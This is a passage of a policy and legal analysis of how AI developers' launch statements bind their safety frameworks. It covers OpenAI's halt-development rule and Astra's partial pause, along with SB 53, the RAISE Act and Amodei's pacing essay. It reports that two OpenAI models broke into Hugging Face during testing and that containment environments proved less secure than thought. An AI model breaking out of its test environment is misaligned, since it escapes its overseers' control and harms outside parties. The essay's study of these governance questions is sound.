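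He acknowledged that his reading might be the idiosyncratic one and said he would push for a clearer text in the next version. But the May explanation is better evidence of what "insider" meant, because Anthropic wrote it months before Habryka raised the question of data-centre executives with the company. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic was right to stop guarding against sophisticated insiders, because the company made that change in the same month that it brought its ASL-3 safeguards into force, when a demanding security standard was about to become a burden.

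## How far launch explanations settle vague words: OpenAI's promise to halt development

People who disagree about how much launch explanations count also disagree about whether those explanations can supply detail that a policy lacks. OpenAI's promise to halt development of models at its Critical level is a useful test because the promise's main words are vague and the company had to apply them in August 2026.

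A halt could cover training, use inside the company, release, or all of these. Anyone checking whether OpenAI kept its promise also needs to know how long the halt should last and who decides that a model has reached the level that triggers it.

### The rule in December 2023

In the beta framework, OpenAI wrote that only models whose risk was High or lower once safeguards were in place "can be developed further". If a model reached Critical, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company committed to having enough safeguards in place by the time it reached that level to bring the risk back down to High. The commitment would not stop work that made the model safer, but OpenAI would continue work that made it more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. In a footnote, it defined development broadly as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology".

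OpenAI added a worked example about cybersecurity. In it, OpenAI's testers discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model still in training will reach Critical within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then does "not continue with the training and development of that model" until its safeguards can bring the risk down to High.

The example is more informative than the rule. It shows that training has to stop, that a forecast is enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop applies to one model, not the whole company. But OpenAI also wrote that the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety, and that pausing would be a last resort, though it might be necessary. Someone defending a partial pause could quote that passage.

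### What people heard at the first launch

OpenAI had described its plans only loosely before the framework came out. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", a name suggesting that the company meant to restrict development as well as release. For the AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI wrote that the framework would provide "a spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes". A spectrum could include anything from extra monitoring to a complete stop, so the phrase does little to clarify the promise to halt development.

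Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), published on launch day and drawing on an interview with Aleksander Mądry, gave the plainest account. It reported that OpenAI "will stop development on models if it can't reduce the risk below critical". This is firmer than the document, which makes an exception for safety work. However, the wording is the reporter's, and the remark Axios quotes from Mądry is about the need for science, so the sentence about stopping can't be treated as his promise.

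The launch statements were clearer about who decides. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's announcement that its leadership was the decision-maker but that the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". Axios reported that the chief executive would make day-to-day decisions and keep the board informed, while KION's headline, *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*, emphasized the board's power. Both reports describe the arrangement in the framework, so here the explanations confirmed the text without adding to it.

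Mowshowitz summarised the Critical level as "can't develop further", which suggests that at least one careful reader took the rule to mean an actual halt to development. He also thought the halt might come too late, because a company that stops only once its model is Critical has already made a Critical model, which he called "a dangerous thing to have around at all". The provision about forecasts partly addresses this, but only if the forecasts are right. He also objected that the decision process treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt in the same way. He wanted the testers, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over continuing.

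### How OpenAI reworded the rule in April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI put the rule in its table of dangerous capabilities. For cybersecurity, the company was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The rules for biological weapons and AI self-improvement are nearly identical.

In 2025 OpenAI dropped the details that had made its 2023 rule usable, even though "halt" sounds stricter than anything in that rule. It no longer gave a worked example, a definition of development or an exception for safety work. To end a halt, OpenAI had needed to have the safeguards in place under the 2023 rule, but the 2025 wording, taken literally, only required it to have specified them. It could therefore end a halt by writing a standard, or avoid halting at all by writing one early enough. Elsewhere, the 2025 document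 required Critical models to have adequate safeguards during development, which prevents the most absurd result.

In April 2025, OpenAI had not written a standard for safeguards at the Critical level. The appendix on safeguards covers only the High level, and the company said it expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical. The promise to halt was therefore partly a placeholder, meaning that OpenAI would not go past this point without deciding how to do so safely.

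OpenAI also changed one of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies this way if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, without human help. In 2023 it had to do this "across all software projects", which Mowshowitz had thought too high a bar. In 2025 it had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI left the other way unchanged, so a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

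OpenAI did not mention halting in its launch post for version 2. It wrote that Critical systems would need safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risks "during development". Someone who read only the post would have expected development to continue under those safeguards, not to stop as the table indicates. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could stop, write its standard, install the safeguards and continue, but the post makes the rule sound softer. OpenAI's list of changes doesn't clarify the rule, because it includes the new column of safeguard guidelines but not the halt.

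OpenAI may have dropped the exception for safety work because it wanted a stricter rule, or because it was shortening a table and took the exception for granted. A sentence in the launch post could have settled this. Most readers would probably still allow the exception because it is sensible, but they would be relying on the rule's purpose or on a superseded document.

Outsiders who read version 2 mostly commented on other weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The escape clause does cover Critical capabilities, but OpenAI would have to announce that it was using the clause and keep its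 protections stronger than the rival's.

| Statement | What must stop | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, December 2023 | Training and development of the model, except safety work | Until safeguards bring the risk down to High | Chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse |
| Axios, launch day 2023 | Development | Until OpenAI can bring the risk below Critical | Chief executive, with the board informed |
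| Framework, April 2025 | "Further development" | Until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse |
| Launch post, April 2025 | Nothing; development needs safeguards | No period given | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |

None of these launch statements defines "further development". If Sam Altman or one of the drafters defined it in an interview or a post at the time, that would be better evidence of what the phrase meant than all of these statements together.

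### The claim that OpenAI had already passed the line

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, said the company would continue to use the Preparedness Framework. The rule on halting was therefore still in force that July, when two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Within days, outside experts were asking whether those models had reached Critical. Nolan quoted Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the definition and asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level,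 and said it was reviewing the incident.

Johnston acknowledged a problem with his reading: the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the models had exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. His doubt applies only to the first way of qualifying, because the second has no severity requirement. But the second does require that the model had "only a high level desired goal", and nearly a month after the break-in the public still did not know what OpenAI had asked the models to do. The experts' case was therefore plausible, but outsiders could not confirm it.

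The 2023 and 2025 launch statements about stopping cover models already found to be Critical, without defining how many severe flaws are enough for that finding. OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol only as High. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named. Deactivating a model ends its development, but OpenAI did not say it was applying the halt rule.

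### Astra and the partial pause

The finding that did involve the rule was about a different model, the upcoming Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that after several days of tests on Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It said that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI introduced tighter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It described these steps as a way to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely", whereas the halt rule requires "further development" to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow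 down development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

In a fuller account on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards models for how well they do a task. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other activities involving Astra were also paused until they met the new security standard, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. But some training and testing of Astra already met the standard and could continue.

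That day, OpenAI still said that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical and had paused parts of its development over safety for the first time. OpenAI's own statement is the better guide to what it had formally concluded by then. OpenAI first said on 1 September that it believed Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

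By that time OpenAI was preparing to release Astra and judged its safeguards sufficient. It had restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. So OpenAI held back much of its training while it thought Astra might be Critical, and had resumed the largest run by the time it announced that Astra was Critical.

It is also hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the rule. In the August account, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it said it had paused for two weeks after the break-in to harden its training systems. If OpenAI would have paused anyway, the pause is weaker evidence that it was following the framework. None of the three posts quotes the promise to halt or explains how the company interpreted it.

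OpenAI has not said who made the decision on Astra either. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and said that leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety. Under the 2023 text, that team gathered the evidence and wrote the monthly reports. The 2025 text makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold, so reorganising the team would not by itself break the rule, though it makes it harder for outsiders to know whose judgement they are relying on.

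### Comparing what OpenAI did with what it had said

Whether OpenAI broke the April 2025 rule depends on when the duty to halt began. The framework applies the halt to a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI did not announce that Astra had reached it until September. On this reading, OpenAI could continue training Astra in August as long as it added safeguards, which the framework also required for models that OpenAI only forecast would become Critical.

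But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. If the same approach applies to Critical, the duty began when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in early August. This seems the more sensible reading, because a rule that applies only once a company is certain gives the company a reason to delay deciding. The 2023 example, in which a forecast was enough, also supports this reading.

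On that reading, OpenAI complied only if the controls it announced on 7 August were already the Critical standard that the rule called for. They might have been, since the possible Critical rating led OpenAI to apply its strictest requirements to Astra. If so, the halt could have begun and ended almost at once. But on 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had been defining stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and had only started to implement them. It didn't call these requirements a Critical standard or add such a standard to the framework. OpenAI was training Astra while that work was still going on, which is hard to describe as a halt.

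OpenAI's conduct fits the 2023 Axios account poorly. It fits the April 2025 launch post much better, since OpenAI kept developing the model and strengthened the safeguards, roughly as it said it would. Anyone who considers explanations part of the promise would therefore have to choose between the two. The 2025 post should get more weight because it explained the rule in force, while the Axios interview was about that rule's predecessor. But a general sentence about safeguards is not a good reason to read "halt further development" as permission to continue some of it. The partial pause would have been easy to defend if OpenAI had written in the post that training could continue in a secure environment.

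OpenAI has a better argument from the rule's purpose. If the rule was meant to stop OpenAI from training a Critical model before it knew how to contain one, pausing the insecure work and continuing the secure work serves much of that purpose. A complete halt might even delay the safety research needed to lift it. But the argument depends on the containment working, and OpenAI had just discovered that its test environments were less secure than it had thought.

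The early statements do rule out some defences. OpenAI could not have said that the rule covered only release, because both versions of the text and both launch explanations covered development. It could not have said that two weeks was always going to be enough, because the text made the length of a halt depend on safeguards rather than a fixed period. And it could not have blamed the decision on the Safety Advisory Group, because it said from the beginning that OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision.

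The launch explanations leave open whether a strong suspicion is enough, whether secure training may continue, and what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI could have answered all of these questions at either launch. The 2023 example shows that it could imagine a case very like Astra's in advance, and keeping that example in 2025 would have given readers a much clearer rule.

Other questions were harder to anticipate. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, not training them, and running a finished model in a test is not obviously "further development" of it. Afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. No launch statement could reasonably have listed that kind of activity. It would also have been difficult in 2023 to say whether a halt on one model should cover training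 for later versions of it, when OpenAI's example treated a model as something that finishes training. An explanation can still give a general principle for such cases, such as stopping everything except safety work when in doubt, but OpenAI's launch statements did not include one.

### The framework OpenAI is rewriting

On 18 August OpenAI also said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect future models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to make such an update before that happened. This meant that it had to apply the placeholder. Constantin quoted Altman as saying that it "is a good time to slow down", but the quote is better evidence of the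 company's mood than of what the rule meant.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether it keeps the promise to halt. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. Such a framework could be stricter than the present rule, because OpenAI would have to justify each large run in advance rather than wait for a model to reach Critical. It could also be weaker, if OpenAI judges its own documentation and no level of danger requires it to stop.

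OpenAI has already written a more precise rule. Under the monitoring system it described in August, certain alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause is a much smaller step than halting a model's development, but staff know what to stop, when to stop it and who has to act. When OpenAI launches the new framework, it could make its promise to halt development almost as clear by explaining what that promise would have required for Astra in August 2026.

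## Whether a company may disown its earlier explanations

When OpenAI publishes its new framework, it may want to disown some of its explanations of the old one. The three views differ on whether it can. If explanations are part of the promise, a company can't withdraw one without the agreement of the people who accepted it. If only the text is binding, the company has nothing to withdraw. If the authors' purpose governs, the company may drop an explanation that no longer serves that purpose. The views differ less once we separate the different things a company might be doing when it disowns an explanation.

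### Changing, correcting and denying

Suppose the imaginary company, which promised testing by "outside experts", told reporters at launch that nobody on its payroll would take part. Two years later, it wants employees from another department to run the tests. It could change the policy by announcing that employees may do the testing from 1 June. It could correct the explanation by saying that its spokesman got the policy wrong at launch and nobody noticed. Or it could deny that it meant what it said, perhaps by claiming that "our payroll" always meant only the team that built the model.

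A company that changes its policy owes people enough notice to act on the change, and reasons that help them judge how far to trust its next promise. That is enough for most people, but notice doesn't help an engineer who already turned down another job because of the old rule. The company could repair some of the damage by letting her leave with shares she would have earned by staying. Similarly, it could release a customer from a long contract.

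A company that corrects an explanation must also admit what it said and that people had good reason to believe it, as Karnofsky did when he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company for this kind of candour, saying that for someone who should never have made a commitment, "the second best time to realize and admit that fact is right now". The correction should also reach whoever heard the original explanation. A company that gave an assurance to a government department should write to the officials, not just add a line to a change log. The case for repairing the loss is stronger than after an ordinary change of policy, because the company's own mistake caused it.

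A company can also use a correction to disguise a rule change. By saying that its spokesman was wrong, the imaginary company implies that the rule always allowed employees to do the testing, so any tests they have already run were within the rules. An announced change would cover only future tests. The company therefore needs evidence for its correction, such as board minutes from the time. Without such evidence, readers can reasonably treat the correction as an amendment that takes effect on the day the company makes it.

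A company can't justify a false denial by giving notice and reasons. If the company can show that it used "payroll" in the narrow sense at launch, it is clarifying what it said and has done nothing wrong. Otherwise, it owes people a retraction. By issuing a false denial, the company also blames listeners for misunderstanding a plain sentence.

Anyone can object when a company falsely denies its earlier explanations, because the denial misreports the past. This holds whether they think only a policy's text is binding or think its purpose governs. Only the view that explanations are part of the promise limits a company's freedom to change its policy openly, and that limit mainly protects people who relied on the old policy.

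### What California requires

Since January 2026, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has required large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Midas Project relied on the duty to comply in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

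Legislators defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The most natural reading is that this means whatever the company publishes as its framework, so a company that fails to do what its chief executive said in an interview probably hasn't broken the duty to comply. But legislators didn't require all the protocols to be in one document, so a launch post that set out a procedure missing from the policy might conceivably count as part of the framework.

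SB 53's ban on false statements covers much more. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its framework. The ban can apply to a blog post or an interview as well as to formal documents. It exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who misdescribes an old version of the policy without looking it up may be acting in good faith but not reasonably.

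SB 53's ban on misleading statements took effect too late to apply to anything a company said in 2023. It could arguably apply to what a company says now about 2023, if that account misleads people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Falsely denying an earlier explanation would then be legally riskier than openly changing the policy, for which SB 53 provides a procedure.

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but apparently doesn't have to give advance notice. Read literally, the statute would let a company change its rule on 1 June, release a model under the new rule on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. The state could answer that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, so the old rule applies until the new one is public. The statute doesn't settle which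 reading is right. Anthropic's promise to publish changes no later than the day they take effect is stricter than the literal reading.

SB 53 gives no remedy to people who relied on the old version of a policy. Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million for each one. For comparison, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) put the proceeds of Anthropic's stock market listing that November at $81 billion.

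### Whether a clarification can be a material change

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". A company could argue that it modifies a framework only by editing its text, so a separate note about what the words mean is not a modification. A critic could answer that a framework consists of protocols, and that a company has modified a protocol if its staff may now skip a step they previously had to take.

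The critic has the better argument. Legislators wanted the public to know how developers manage risk, and they told courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. If interpretations never counted as changes, a company could avoid explaining any change by calling it an interpretation. Companies interpret their policies constantly, and it would be absurd to make them publish every judgement about whether a test result was borderline, but the word "material" can exclude such judgements.

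The clarification changed nothing if the company's reading was right all along, but otherwise the company has either changed its rule or broken it. The provision is therefore circular, because nobody can apply it without first deciding what the rule originally meant, and launch explanations may be some of the best evidence of that.

A company can mostly avoid the problem by adding any clarification that exempts a model from a safeguard to the framework itself and publishing a justification. OpenAI could easily have done this in February 2026, but it would not have excused an earlier breach.

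### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is very similar. The bill containing its final amendments, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same duty to comply, the same 30 days for justifying a material modification, and the same ban on misleading statements with the same exception. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

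California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. If regulators enforce New York's wording strictly, companies will have to put more of their explanations in the formal text and leave less for posts and interviews. New York is also setting up an office to carry out the law, and the act has a section on rulemaking, so officials there might be able to define what counts as material.

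Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that, as in California, someone who relied on a company's statement can't sue under the act.

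The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) works differently because companies choose whether to sign it. It is meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, but Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that it creates no binding obligations of its own. Developers may show compliance with the act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

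Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, and to notifying the EU's AI Office. When they update it, they are supposed to include a change log explaining how and why it changed. The AI Office therefore receives each version from the company, with the company's reasons at the time. If a company later gave a different account of what an old version meant, officials could compare that account with what the company originally submitted.

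### Older laws that might apply

None of these three measures replaces the general law on misleading statements and broken promises. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties in place. Amodei similarly argues that complying with a future federal AI statute should not protect companies from liability for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

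The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. The FTC also warned that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, which would help a customer who heard a definite promise to pause and never saw the amendment clause. The standard requires a customer, however, so it fits a business that chose Claude over a rival because of the pause commitment but applies poorly to a researcher or an official who bought nothing.

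The FTC has been particularly strict about retroactive changes to privacy promises. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it already had. The FTC called the retroactive change an unfair practice, and Gateway settled. In 2024 the agency's staff warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms so they could train models on people's data.

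Habryka's hypothetical case about private messages is nearly the same as Gateway's. A change like Anthropic's, which applies only to future decisions, is harder to attack on this ground. The FTC has generally objected much less to new privacy policies for information a company has yet to collect, provided people get fair notice.

A California case involved statements more like a blog post about safety. Nike had answered critics of conditions in its Asian suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that such statements could fall under false advertising laws, because Nike was telling potential buyers facts about its own business. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and the parties settled. Voters have since limited private suits of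 this kind to people who lost money or property.

Securities law covers statements to investors, and it has mattered more to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It can apply to interviews as well as official filings. But speakers are liable only if they knew a statement was false or misleading, or were reckless about it, and courts disregard vague corporate self-praise, or puffery. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The court reasoned that the code expressed aspirations and so could not be false in the sense the law requires. By contrast, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a federal judge in Texas let shareholders proceed with some claims that BP had misdescribed how far it had implemented a new safety system.

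On this approach, "we take safety extremely seriously" is puffery, and "the required safeguards were in place before we released the model" is a factual claim. A promise to pause falls between the two. It can be fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but a sincere promise doesn't become fraudulent if the company later changes its mind.

Promissory estoppel is the doctrine that best fits the engineer's situation. It lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if the speaker should have expected someone to act on it, the person did act on it, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. In a 1981 Minnesota case, a pharmacist accepted a job by telephone, resigned from his old one and turned down another offer, but the new employer then hired someone else. The court held that he was entitled to compensation for what he had given up.

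The promise must also be clear. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman whose former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her said that a Yahoo executive had promised her over the phone to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed, but remarked that a general policy of monitoring the site would not have been enough. So a recruiter's answer to a candidate's question is a much better basis for a claim than a post addressed to everyone. The company could still reply that the candidate knew, or should have known, that the policy allowed amendments.

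Anthropic would find it hard to deny that it expects job candidates to care about its safety practices. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company had recruited thousands of people, and that many joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". He tells new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He didn't name the RSP, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention such practices to seem a good cultural fit. Amodei's remark still helps anyone trying to show that Anthropic could foresee reliance.

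| Law | Who can bring a case | Can it apply to a post or interview? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, duty to comply | State attorney general | Only if the statement is part of the framework | Companies decide what goes into the framework |
| SB 53 and RAISE, false statements | State attorney general | Yes, from 2026 in California and 2027 in New York | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
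| FTC rule on deception | FTC | Yes, if it is likely to influence customers | Showing that customers cared |
| Securities fraud | Regulators and investors | Yes | Puffery, and proof of knowledge or recklessness |
| Promissory estoppel | The person who relied | Yes, but a personal assurance is a better basis | A clear promise and a real loss |

No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a company's explanation of its AI safety policy.

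### What companies would do in response

Holding companies to every remark would discourage staff such as Hubinger from answering questions. Companies would also choose vaguer words, as Google DeepMind did when it described what it aimed to do. SB 53 already encourages this, because a company can be penalized for breaking its framework, but the act sets no minimum strength for the framework's safeguards.

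A company might also be held to a rule it now thinks is harmful. Anthropic believes that a long pause by one careful developer could leave AI development to careless ones. If Anthropic is right, holding it to its 2023 explanations would make the world more dangerous, including for the people who benefited from the promise.

If companies can disown their explanations without consequence, listeners learn very little from them. Suppose that five out of ten companies would really stop training if their safeguards fell behind, and the other five wouldn't. If they can take back their words without consequence, all ten will say they would stop, and the chance that any one of them is sincere is still 50%. If disowning the statement would harm a company enough to deter four of the five insincere ones, only six will make it, and five of those will be sincere, which raises the chance to about 83%. The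 sincere companies benefit too, because job candidates and regulators have more reason to believe them.

The best compromise is to let companies change their rules but require them to be honest about what they said before. If an employee innocently misdescribed a rule, the company would only have to correct the mistake, rather than spend years following a rule it never adopted, so it would have less reason to silence its staff. It could also drop a harmful rule, but it couldn't pretend the rule had never existed, so people would be more careful about believing its next one.

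A company that may always change its mind, as long as it says so, has promised rather little, and the engineer could fairly say that honesty in 2026 doesn't give her back what she gave up in 2023. Her claim to repair is modest if she relied only on a public post that mentioned future revisions. It would be much stronger if someone at the company had personally assured her that the central rule would stay.

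### Amodei's essay of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 contains several statements that people may later want to hold Anthropic to. He published it on his own website, but that makes little difference because he is the chief executive and was announcing company decisions. He described the company's voluntary actions as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". That wording doesn't oblige Anthropic to formalise anything, and it shows that the steps were not yet part of its formal policy. Two days later, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version of the RSP as the newest.

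Anthropic is most clearly answerable for what Amodei said it had already done. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks". He added that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The first statement would be false if the run had secretly begun in December, and the second would be false if a break-in had caused the delay. Both are specific enough to be tested under SB 53 and securities law.

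They could also be true and still misleading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and be using the delay for the next stage of work on them, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't check this, but the external evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names them as METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Another commenter expected an employee to blow the whistle if the delay was a cover for racing ahead. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

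The essay is much less clear about what happens in January. Anthropic may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". ABC News reported that the company will extend the delay in that case, while Johnson reported that it could. The difference matters less than it seems, because Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied. Amodei said the next generation of models would require a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time, but his announcement of the delay included no measure of that standard. A critic could object if Anthropic started training without first judging its progress, but would struggle to prove that its judgement was wrong.

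Some readers will wrongly remember the six-week delay as applying to the model's public release rather than its training. Johnson's article describes it that way, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions the release, though her article correctly says that the company had pushed back training. The essay describes a separate pause in releases, which has no stated length and lasts "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anyone who accuses Anthropic next year of breaking a six-week promise about releases will be relying on a reporter's mistake.

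The clearest statement about future conduct concerns a waiting period. Amodei wrote that for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, "we will not apply that model to research" meant to improve future models (quoted in full in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). "Will not" and "each model" sound like a standing rule. But Amodei also said that Anthropic was adopting the waiting period "as an experiment", and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he presented it as a small first step.

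A fair reading is that the rule covers every such model until Anthropic announces that the experiment is over. Anthropic would break the rule by using the next frontier model for this research on its third day, but it could end the experiment after one or two models if it announced that first.

People have already calculated what the rule would achieve if it lasted. Häggström, who calls it a promise and thinks it hopelessly inadequate, multiplied 14 days by six future generations of models and got 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the rule a "commitment to adopt, as an experiment". He projects that keeping it throughout a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining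 would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both writers state their assumptions, but readers who remember only the totals will expect the waiting period to continue. Anthropic could correct that now by saying how long the experiment will run.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The company had by then begun to do so. He didn't make the commitment depend on rivals doing the same, and he didn't say how long it would last. If Anthropic removed the evaluators because competitors had none, critics could fairly quote Amodei's sentence, and the company couldn't reply that it had only expressed a hope.

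The sentence people are most likely to quote is a parenthetical. After saying he believed it was possible to build AI safely, Amodei added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This sounds stronger than anything in the current RSP, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Read literally, it allows them to carry on even if they think safety is unlikely, as long as they think it is possible. The sentence would matter if internal records showed that they had concluded AI couldn't be built safely and had continued anyway.
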